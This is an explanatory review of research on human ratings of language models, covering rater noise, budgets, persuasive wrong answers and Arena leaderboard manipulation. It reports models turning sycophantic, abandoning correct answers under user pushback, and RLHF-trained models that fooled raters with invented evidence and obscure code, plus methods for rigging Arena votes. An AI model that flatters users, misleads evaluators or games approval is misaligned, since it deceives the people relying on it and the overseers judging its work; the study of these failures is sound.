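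The total-variation results are less impressive given how few items they cover. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item covers eight comments, and 250 ratings with 240 per item cover one tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulation because B is equally noisy on every item. A real model might fail only on sarcasm or on medical questions, and a test with eight comments would probably miss that. Noise of 30% is also a large flaw, and smaller flaws require more ratings. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected ratings because that would have cost too much.

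In an earlier simulation of ratings on a numerical scale, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*) found that five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common metrics. Even with 1,000 items, an evaluation based on mean error needed at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference between their simulated models. Mean error here is the average distance between a model's average answer and the raters' average for the same item.

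The best division of the budget again depended on the metric, and Homan and colleagues explain why with an example. Suppose A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12. If another set of raters changes A's error to 0.11, A still wins the item, so a metric that counts wins benefits more from extra items than from extra raters. The mean error is affected by such changes, which more raters per item would make smaller.

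### Keeping track of who gave each rating

Both simulations treat every rating as if a different person had given it. In practice, one rater usually judges many items and brings the same tastes to all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings in a way that accounts for this.

All the raters in DICES judged all the conversations, so the researchers could either use the same group of raters for every conversation or draw new raters for each one. With 5,000 ratings and 30% of model B's answers replaced at random, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 with the same raters and 0.019 with new ones. (A lower p-value means stronger evidence that the models differ.) With 20% of the answers replaced, 25,000 ratings were enough to detect a difference when each conversation had new raters, but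 50,000 were not enough when the raters stayed the same.

The effect on the Toxicity dataset was larger. People rated its comments in batches of 20, with the same raters for the whole batch. Keeping these batches together raised the budget needed for accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500. For mean error it rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best K went from 9 to 20.

Ignoring who gave each rating therefore makes an evaluation look more precise than it is. The size of this effect is less certain, because each comment in the Toxicity dataset has only five raters. To simulate 20 raters, the researchers had to draw repeatedly from the same five people, which is a poor substitute for adding 15 new ones.

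### Translation rankings favour more items

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about raters per item. They had professional translators mark errors in machine translations of 181 documents, produced by 15 English-to-German systems and 13 English-to-Chinese systems. Three translators judged each translation. An automatic rule converted the type and severity of each error into a score, and the systems were ranked by their average scores.

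As in MultiPref, disagreements between the translators tend to cancel out when their ratings are combined across many items. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 no relationship. For pairs of English-Chinese translators, it averaged 0.29 when each ranked the systems on a single document and 0.85 when each ranked them over all the documents both had judged.

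The researchers then sampled from these ratings to create many smaller studies and checked how often a second study confirmed the first. If the first study found system A significantly better than B and C significantly better than D, the second had to rank both A above B and C above D to confirm it. The stable ranking probability is the share of study pairs in which the second confirms the first.

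For the same number of ratings, studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend a single rating per item.

Stability was much higher when the same translator judged every system's version of a document, so the translator's harshness affected every system equally. For English-German, stability roughly doubled compared with assigning translations to raters without this constraint.

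The researchers also recommend giving all raters an equal share of the work, but the evidence for this is mixed. Equal shares helped in English-German, but the English-Chinese studies were more stable when a few raters did most of the work. The researchers suggest this is because the English-Chinese translators disagreed too much on individual documents.

Riley and colleagues could only compare one rating with two, because no translation had more than three. They also warn that the advice may not apply to other raters, since theirs were experienced professionals.

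### What the ratings are supposed to estimate

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they estimate different things. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by average score. If R is the total number of ratings, and the raters are independent, then:

variance of the average = item/N + noise/(N·K) = (K·item + noise) / R

"Item" is the item variance, and "noise" combines all the other parts of the variance. For a fixed R, every increase in K makes the average less precise. With the variances from the earlier example (0.4 for items and 0.6 for the rest), a study with ten raters per item would need 4.6 times as many ratings as a study with one rater per item to achieve the same precision.

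Total variation and mean error require a good estimate of how people respond to each item, which one rating per item cannot provide. Suppose that in one set of 1,000 comments everyone finds half toxic and nobody objects to the rest, while in another set of 1,000 every comment splits people evenly. With one rating per comment, about 500 comments in each set would be labelled "toxic", so the sets would look the same. Collecting ten ratings per comment would make the difference obvious.

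Korn and Welty, who also worked on *Forest vs Tree*, similarly recommend more items for checking whether a model matches the majority, and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. But with only one rater per item, a majority vote is the same as an average. If 60% of people approve of every one of a model's outputs, its true majority score is 100%, but single ratings will put it at about 60%. This may still show which model is better, but an evaluator who wants the majority's verdict on each output needs more raters for each one.

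Collecting one rating per item still requires several raters across the test, since a single rater's tastes would otherwise decide the result. The formula also assumes that a new item costs no more than another rating. If a professional has to spend a day writing each test task, the money may be better spent on more raters per item.

### How many preferences are enough?

Dividing the budget well does not help if the budget is too small. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a formula for the number of pairwise preferences needed to detect a difference between two models.

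Suppose people really prefer model B to model A by 52 to 48. With n independent judgments, the standard error of B's win rate is about 0.5/√n. For the result to be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors above 50%. To have a 90% chance of getting such a result, B's true rate must be another 1.28 standard errors above that threshold. B's lead of 0.02 over an even split therefore has to equal 3.24 standard errors:

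0.02 = 3.24 × 0.5/√n, so n = (1.62 / 0.02)² ≈ 6,600

In general, n is about 2.63 divided by the square of the lead over 50%:

| True preference | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 66 |
| 60 to 40 | 263 |
| 55 to 45 | 1,052 |
| 52 to 48 | 6,575 |
| 51 to 49 | 26,300 |

A study with 500 judgments would detect a 52 to 48 preference only about one time in seven, so finding no difference in a study of that size is very weak evidence that the models are equally good. The formula counts only judgments that pick a winner. If a fifth of judgments are ties, the evaluator needs about 8,200 in total to get 6,600 decisive ones.

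The paper suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the lead before setting the budget. A pilot of that size can reveal a large lead but is little use for a small one. In the paper's example, model B wins 56% of 50 judgments, which implies a budget of 731 judgments. But the margin of error is about 14 points, so the true rate could be from 42% to 70%.

How often evaluators face such small gaps depends on which models they compare. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena, six had a preference of 60 to 40 or closer. The typical pair had a preference of about 82 to 18 and needed only 26 judgments, but the paper's abstract states that most comparisons have small margins. Small gaps are probably more common when developers compare two versions of the same model.

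The paper also argues that a fixed set of prompts makes differences between models easier to detect, because preferences varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench than on Chatbot Arena. Its own figures don't support this very well, since the gaps between models were slightly smaller on MT-Bench at the 10th, 25th and 50th percentiles. The paper proves that concentrating ratings on the most revealing prompts cannot help much when the difference between two models is spread evenly over many kinds of prompt.

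Even 6,600 judgments measure only the preferences of the people who gave them. In MultiPref, switching between experts and crowdworkers typically moved a model's win rate by about two points, as much as B's lead in the worked example. An evaluator who collected all 6,600 judgments from crowdworkers could be fairly confident that crowdworkers preferred B. But experts might still prefer A, and collecting more judgments from crowdworkers would not reveal that.

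## Controlled experiments: what leads raters to accept wrong answers

Resampling can show that other raters would have reached a different verdict, but not which raters were right. To measure how often raters accept wrong answers, researchers need outputs whose correctness they already know. They can then change one feature of the outputs, such as tone, and see whether raters miss more mistakes. Knowing which features hide mistakes is important because, under the approval formula, a model whose mistakes are harder to spot can outscore a more accurate one.

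### Assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues suspected that people are more likely to believe a statement if it sounds confident or uses sophisticated language. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They told the models, in instructions the raters could not see, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and uncertain, to use technical language, or to use words a child would understand. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 outputs. The researchers also checked 300 examples and treated their own judgements as the expert standard.

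These are the shares of outputs in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The experts found about twice as many factual errors in the assertive outputs as in the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found less than a third as many in the assertive outputs as in the cautious ones. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they accepted at least 43% of the cautious outputs that contained an error and at least 91% of the assertive ones. These figures are rough because the experts checked only some of the outputs. The crowdworkers also noticed fewer misrepresentations of the request when the output was assertive.

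Complex language did not have the same effect on factual errors, since the crowdworkers found about as many in simple outputs as in complex ones. It did seem to hide repetition from the crowdworkers, who found it in 3.2% of the complex outputs, while the experts found it in 15.2%.

The expert percentages come from small samples. They match 14 errors in 57 assertive outputs and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The crowdworkers judged more outputs, so the evidence that they marked fewer errors in assertive outputs is stronger than the evidence that those outputs really contained more errors.

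The instructions also changed the content of the outputs. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a cautious answer that claimed ignorance of the subject and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to contain fewer claims that could be wrong. A cleaner test would keep an answer's claims fixed and change only the tone.

The crowdworkers probably didn't check many facts. They were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, and their median pay was over £13 an hour. They therefore typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two outputs.

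Overall scores may favour assertive outputs even more. Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68, though this could also mean that better answers tend to sound more assertive. Factual errors lower the overall score only a little, so a confident answer may lose little even when the rater spots a mistake in it.

Asking raters to look for errors may help slightly. When the same people checked for errors and gave an overall score, their scores followed the errors more closely than scores from people who had not seen the list of errors. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, but some of the difference would appear even without priming, because a rater who wrongly thinks an output contains an error will also tend to score it low.

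### Longer answers

The crowdworkers in the same study preferred longer outputs, up to the point where repetition became a problem. The researchers did not control length, so the longer outputs may have been better. Hosking and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to the wordy, chatty style, but they compared different answers rather than the same answer at different lengths. *JudgmentBench* came closer to a direct test by reversing which legal answer was longer, and it linked much of the lawyers' preference to length.

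Length could make mistakes harder to find, even for a rater who doesn't prefer long answers. Suppose a rater has three minutes and needs 30 seconds to look up each claim. They can check every claim in an answer with six claims, but only a quarter of the claims in an answer with 24. If each answer contains one false claim, the rater will always find it in the short answer but miss it three times out of four in the long one.

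### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of task. They then looked for a cause in existing preference data, where raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views.

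That finding doesn't show that raters accept wrong answers, because the user may be right. In a second test by Sharma and colleagues, people and reward models chose a convincingly written sycophantic response over a correct one "a non-negligible fraction of the time". However, Wen and colleagues point out that the prompt in the human study told the model to deceive people, so the test can't show how often an ordinary model would write such persuasive wrong answers.

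*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisits the preference data, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. In three datasets, including Chatbot Arena, the preferred responses were slightly more validating on average. Ties were common, though, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. If a user writes that antibiotics don't cure colds, a rater who prefers the response that agrees is not making a mistake. The paper concludes that pressure to agree depends on the claim, the user, the subject and how the ratings were collected. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more sycophancy in preferred responses than in rejected ones across four datasets.

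Users who rate their own conversations may be especially poor at catching this kind of error. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research by Fanous and colleagues on medical and mathematical questions, in which a model changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. If that user is also the rater, they already believe the wrong answer. The paper also summarises studies in which users rated sycophantic responses higher in quality and sycophantic models as less biased.

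### Training a model on approval

If raters approve of persuasive wrong answers, training a model to win their approval might teach it to write more of them. Wen and colleagues tested this by measuring how often raters accepted a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF.

The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests (34 on average).

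The researchers ran RLHF with three different rewards:

- **Reading, task-specific:** a reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind.
- **Reading, general:** a reward model imitated votes from Chatbot Arena.
- **Programming:** the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. This stood in for human raters, who in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

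People then judged outputs from before and after training for 250 questions per task. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a practice round. These raters had three minutes per output, could consult the passage, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The programming raters were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes per output, could run the program on their own tests, and earned between $1 and $9. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an output.

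| | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After training with the task-specific reward, the raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

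The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. There were probably about 100 such questions per setting. If each output had one rating, the margin of error on the 24-point rise is about 13 points.

The raters don't seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming.

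As a control, the researchers also trained models with a reward for being correct. The false acceptance rate rose much less for these models, which suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than the extra training, caused most of the increase.

### Why the wrong answers were convincing

Before training, the model's wrong answers to reading questions were often easy to spot. For example, one argument began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and raters found the made-up evidence more believable. One rater was persuaded that a wrong answer was right by invented statistics about open access publishing.

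Raters had access to the passage, but three minutes was too little time for most people to read it in full and check such evidence against it. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people need about 15 minutes to read.

In programming, the trained model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions. Raters who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. One rater approved a program that passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

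Wen and colleagues also report that raters became more confident in some of their wrong verdicts, but the pay scheme makes the programming figures hard to interpret. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75% confidence, while an incorrect one earned $1 and $2 respectively. Any rater with more than a one-in-six chance of being right would therefore expect to earn the most by claiming full confidence. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence ratings as probabilities.

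"Unsure" counted as a rejection, so some of the rise in false acceptance could come from raters who moved from "unsure" to mild agreement. That shift would still raise the model's approval score, but it is a smaller failure than changing from a firm "wrong" to a firm "right".

### Flaws in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the code from this experiment because they wanted to build on it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report two problems in the reading task that they would call major bugs if they occurred in a commercial training pipeline.

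The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. Because they could not check the argument against the passage, they could reward it for sounding right even when it was wrong.

The model in training did not receive the whole passage either, because the code cut the text off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the answer, and it judged that about 86 to 88% did not. A model that answered the remaining 12 to 14% perfectly and guessed the rest would be right only about 56% of the time. There was little room for correctness to improve, whatever the reward. (There was some, since correctness did rise in the control that rewarded correct answers, assuming that it used the same shortened passages.)

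After training in the rerun, each model favoured one letter, either A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time. The starting model that the original researchers had published already chose B 88.5% of the time.

The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and programs could be no longer than 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused raters. In the forum version of the critique (2025), Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

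Next, they repaired the reading task by giving both the model and the reward model the full passage, and repeated the training with the general reward. This required a model that could handle longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. With the passage available, the model earned more reward by getting better at the task.

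The rerun changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues also tested the new model and prompts with the original cuts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern they call reward hacking, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return.

This result partly contradicts their own summary, which attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing text. If that were so, the reward hacking should have come back when they removed the text again. The newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, but they did not test these separately. The new prompt told the reward model not to trust quotations that weren't in the passage, which seems especially relevant because made-up evidence was one of the main things that had fooled the human raters.

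A model can also become more misleading without becoming less accurate. If its accuracy stays at 50% while its arguments become more persuasive, raters will accept more wrong answers. The rerun could not detect this because it had no human raters. It also left out programming and the task-specific reward. That reward produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, although its reward model also lacked the passage.

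### The reply from Wen and colleagues

The forum version of the critique, posted on 1 December 2025, includes a reply from the original researchers. They write that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. Human raters with limited time can't check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article imitates realistic supervision. They add that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They did not instruct the model to deceive or reward it for deceiving people, so they still consider the result unintended.

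This has some merit, since real raters do judge answers that they haven't fully checked. But the raters in this experiment had the passage for three minutes, and the reward model was never given it. In their critique, Chandna and colleagues point out that when judges in earlier research could not read the whole story, they had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a debate between two models.

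The reply also calls the experiment a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers build with a particular flaw to study it. Such research is reasonable, but the description is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which claims to study "a standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasts itself with experiments that induce bad behaviour on purpose.

The two sides also disagree about disclosure. Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions these features of the setup. An appendix table does list the inputs to the task-specific reward model, and the passage is not among them. But the table also omits the passage from the inputs to the model in training, which did receive part of it, so a reader could not have worked out from the table what either model received.

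### What remains after the critique

The experiment supports two claims, and the critique affects them differently. The first, that this model's outputs misled raters more after training, still stands because the raters had the passage, the researchers knew the right answers, and raters accepted many more of the wrong ones. The flaws in training may explain why the model wrote persuasive wrong answers, but the raters still accepted them. However, nobody has repeated the human study, so the claim depends on 45 raters and two small models.

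This is the most important claim for anyone who evaluates models by human ratings, because someone who had only the approval rates would have concluded that the model had improved.

The other claim, that ordinary RLHF causes this, is now in doubt. A developer who gave the model and the reward model enough information might get a more accurate model instead. But the critics reran only one of the three settings and used no raters, so they have not shown that ordinary RLHF avoids the problem. They don't dispute the general risk, and say the problem has already occurred in deployed systems that learned from users' feedback. To settle this, someone would need to train a current model with the full text and have people judge its wrong answers before and after training.

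### Newer models and expert raters

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, who judged a 2026 model, picked the answer intended to be worse in about a third of their pairwise comparisons. This suggests that expertise doesn't prevent such mistakes, but the figure is not a false acceptance rate because there was no answer key.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the raters relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. They also mixed up criteria such as correctness and relevance, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did. The tasks and the rating form both changed between rounds, and the chatbots may have changed too, so the study can't establish that denser tasks were the cause.

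Oliveira and colleagues also report that errors have shifted from wrong facts and unstable reasoning towards fluent answers that distort the meaning or add plausible-looking citations. If the remaining mistakes of newer models are mostly of this second kind, raters probably accept them more often than they accepted wrong answers in older experiments.

Users may still be better off with the newer models. Suppose an old model is right 60% of the time and raters accept 40% of its wrong answers, while a new model is right 90% of the time and raters accept 80% of its wrong answers. Raters then accept a wrong answer from the old model in 16% of cases and from the new one in 8%, because the new model makes a quarter as many mistakes.

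### Known answers and time limits

Raters' error rates on questions with known answers may not carry over to claims that are hard to test. A reading question has a reliable answer because people with enough time can find it, but even unlimited time may not settle whether a research proposal is promising.

Some features of the reading task probably led raters to accept wrong answers more often than they would elsewhere. Each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the researchers chose outputs so that about half were wrong. But the raters also had the source text and extra pay for being right, which many raters of real outputs lack.

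The time limit could matter more than any of these. People without a limit produced the answer key for the reading task, so the false acceptance rate would almost certainly fall if raters had half an hour instead of three minutes. Wen and colleagues used only one limit per task, so their results can't show how quickly it would fall, or whether the trained model's answers would still be harder to judge. Their limits are fairly generous compared with crowdsourced feedback, where they suggest users may spend only a minute. But the professionals in GDPval took over an hour per comparison, so the 65% figure is a poor guide to how often they accept bad work.

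## Deployed systems: public leaderboards and user feedback

In an experiment, researchers choose the questions and know the answers, whereas people using a public model ask their own questions and rate the replies without an answer key. The best-known public collection of such ratings comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website where anyone can compare models for free.

### How Arena collects votes

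On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, calling a tie or marking both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made while the models are anonymous count towards the leaderboard.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, counting each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss. The scores estimate how often visitors would prefer one model's answers to another's on the prompts they submit.

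Using real requests is a big advantage, because researchers who write test prompts can only guess what people will ask. But Arena does not control the mix of prompts, and its voters are whoever chooses to visit. It describes them as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but that does not show how closely they resemble the users of any particular product. Nobody checks whether the winning answer was correct. A visitor who does not know the answer may well choose the more confident reply, as crowdworkers seemed to do in the experiments on assertive answers.

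Only "both are bad" votes measure whether answers are good enough, and visitors' standards for that change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

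Since the models were the same, either the voters had become harder to please or they were asking harder questions. Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the rise remained after they controlled for the language and difficulty of the prompts, and also appeared within the same person's votes. Both checks are imperfect, because the data included difficulty tags but not the prompts themselves, and identified people by network address, which several people can share.

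The share of decisive votes won by the stronger of the two models showed no trend in 2024. A ranking can therefore stay accurate while visitors grow less satisfied with every model on it.

Someone who tracked only the "both are bad" votes would have made the reverse mistake and concluded that models had not improved. Across the whole site, these were 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, but Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. To compare such verdicts across months, an evaluator can keep some unchanged models in the test and subtract the shift in their ratings. When Chen and colleagues estimated the shift from other models' votes, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

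### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leading model. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, and pick the closest rival to the leader.
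2. Estimate how much the gap between the two would change without each vote.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the model again, and see whether the order has changed.

The last step ensures that every reported change is real, though the shortcut can miss others. The check takes under three minutes on a personal computer.

On a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to change the leader. The top two models were versions of GPT-4, named GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-4-1106-preview. Both of the removed votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. (The paper contradicts itself about which version led, but removing a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-1106-preview must have been second.)

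Surprising results have the most influence on a Bradley-Terry score. If a model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a loss pulls its score down about 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up. An upset may come from a careless click or a visitor with unusual taste, but the stronger model may also have given a worse answer.

Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other datasets, including basketball results:

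| Dataset | Who or what decided the winner | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, chat | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | The game | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena, chat | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena, web development | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
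| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

This is a worst-case test, which looks for the most damaging votes to remove. An election won by a single vote would fail it even if officials had counted every ballot correctly. When the researchers instead removed a random 1% of the Arena chat votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed a random 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97% of trials. On every other dataset, removing a random 1% never changed the leader.

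The 0.003% figure therefore shows that the top two models were almost tied. It doesn't show that the rest of the leaderboard was arbitrary, though three votes were enough to swap fifth and sixth place. Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking, in which models share a rank if their confidence intervals overlap. Changing the top rank there took 29 votes, still only 0.05%.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust than Arena because it has expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. The expert raters can't be the main reason, since MT-Bench was also far more robust when an LLM judge did the rating. The gap between the top two models probably matters more. MT-Bench has only six models, and its top two were GPT-4 and Claude-v1, while Arena's were two versions of the same model. The researchers found that rankings were easier to reverse when scores were closer. Telling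 two such similar models apart can take thousands of votes.

### Careless and hostile voters

Arena visitors earn nothing for voting carefully. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated careless voting by replacing some votes in a public Arena dataset of about 55,000 with random ones. They tracked three of the dataset's 64 models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st.

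They then simulated a developer who votes for its own model whenever it appears. With 10% hostile votes, Mistral-7b-instruct rose seven places and Llama-2-7b-chat rose four. The paper's figures for the third model are inconsistent but imply a rise of at least nine, so the "up to 5 places" in the abstract understates the effect of hostile voting. The exact numbers are not very reliable. With 1% hostile votes, Llama-2-7b-chat fell two places, which extra support can't explain, so random variation probably affects the other results too. All three models were also rarely sampled, which makes their rankings easier to change.

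Nobody knows how many Arena voters are careless. Hostile voters must work out which model wrote an anonymous answer. A developer can test for its own model by checking whether the answer uses words that model would be likely to choose. The researchers' version of this test recognised at least 91% of each target model's answers and wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of other models' answers to the target. In October 2024, they sent 100 automated prompts to the live site and got past its bot checks, voting "tie" each time to avoid distorting the results.

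Arena looks for abnormal voters by comparing each network address's votes with past patterns, but a determined attacker could evade this by changing address. Removing voters who disagree with others wouldn't work well either, because careful voters can disagree too. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed computer science students clear criteria and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, and the students' agreement never exceeded 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

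### Testing many versions and publishing one

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under codenames. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues combined data on two million votes and 243 models. They found 27 private variants from Meta on the site in March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March.

A company that tests many variants and publishes the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. Every score contains some random error, and the highest of several scores is likely to have an error in its favour. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

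Chance alone could easily produce that gap. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. With the same margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high, which is equivalent to winning 53% of contests against an equally good model. These are rough calculations that treat the errors as independent. The paper's simulation suggests larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

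Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. Arena estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes arrive. It also said that any company may test as many variants as capacity allows, under a policy that has been public since March 2024.

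Overlapping intervals don't remove the problem, because companies advertise the score and the rank, not the interval. But Arena is right that the bias fades. If a score starts 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and 2,000 fresh votes are added to the average, about 6.6 points of the bias remain. In its reply, Arena promised to label scores "provisional" until a model has 2,000 fresh votes after release, if the company tested more than ten variants at once. By this estimate, more than half of the bias could remain when the label is removed.

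Arena also argues that helping companies find their best model is good. This is fair when the variants really differ, since the winner then deserves its higher score. But the winner is the variant that Arena's visitors like most, so a company that selects among dozens of variants this way is fitting its model to their tastes. Arena's first reply stressed that it publishes only the released model's score, but a company can still use the private scores to decide which model to release. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the reply ignored the incentive to select models this way.

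Companies can also learn those tastes from Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the result does not show how much the model would gain with human voters.

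Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers who wrote the paper worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

### Llama 4 and the version people voted on

Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4, which Willison quotes, praised the performance and cost of a model named Maverick and said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on Arena. Developers could download a different version.

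Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and changed its own policies. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

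heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its headline, that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

The votes may have been an accurate record of what visitors preferred, but people mistakenly treated them as evidence about a different model with nearly the same name. Anyone citing the score could have avoided this mistake by checking whether the rated version was the released one.

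### Removing the effect of style

In August 2024, several months before Llama 4, Arena had introduced a correction for length and formatting, which it calls style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. Style control adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for differences in style between the two answers. With length alone, the formula is:

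log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + c × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

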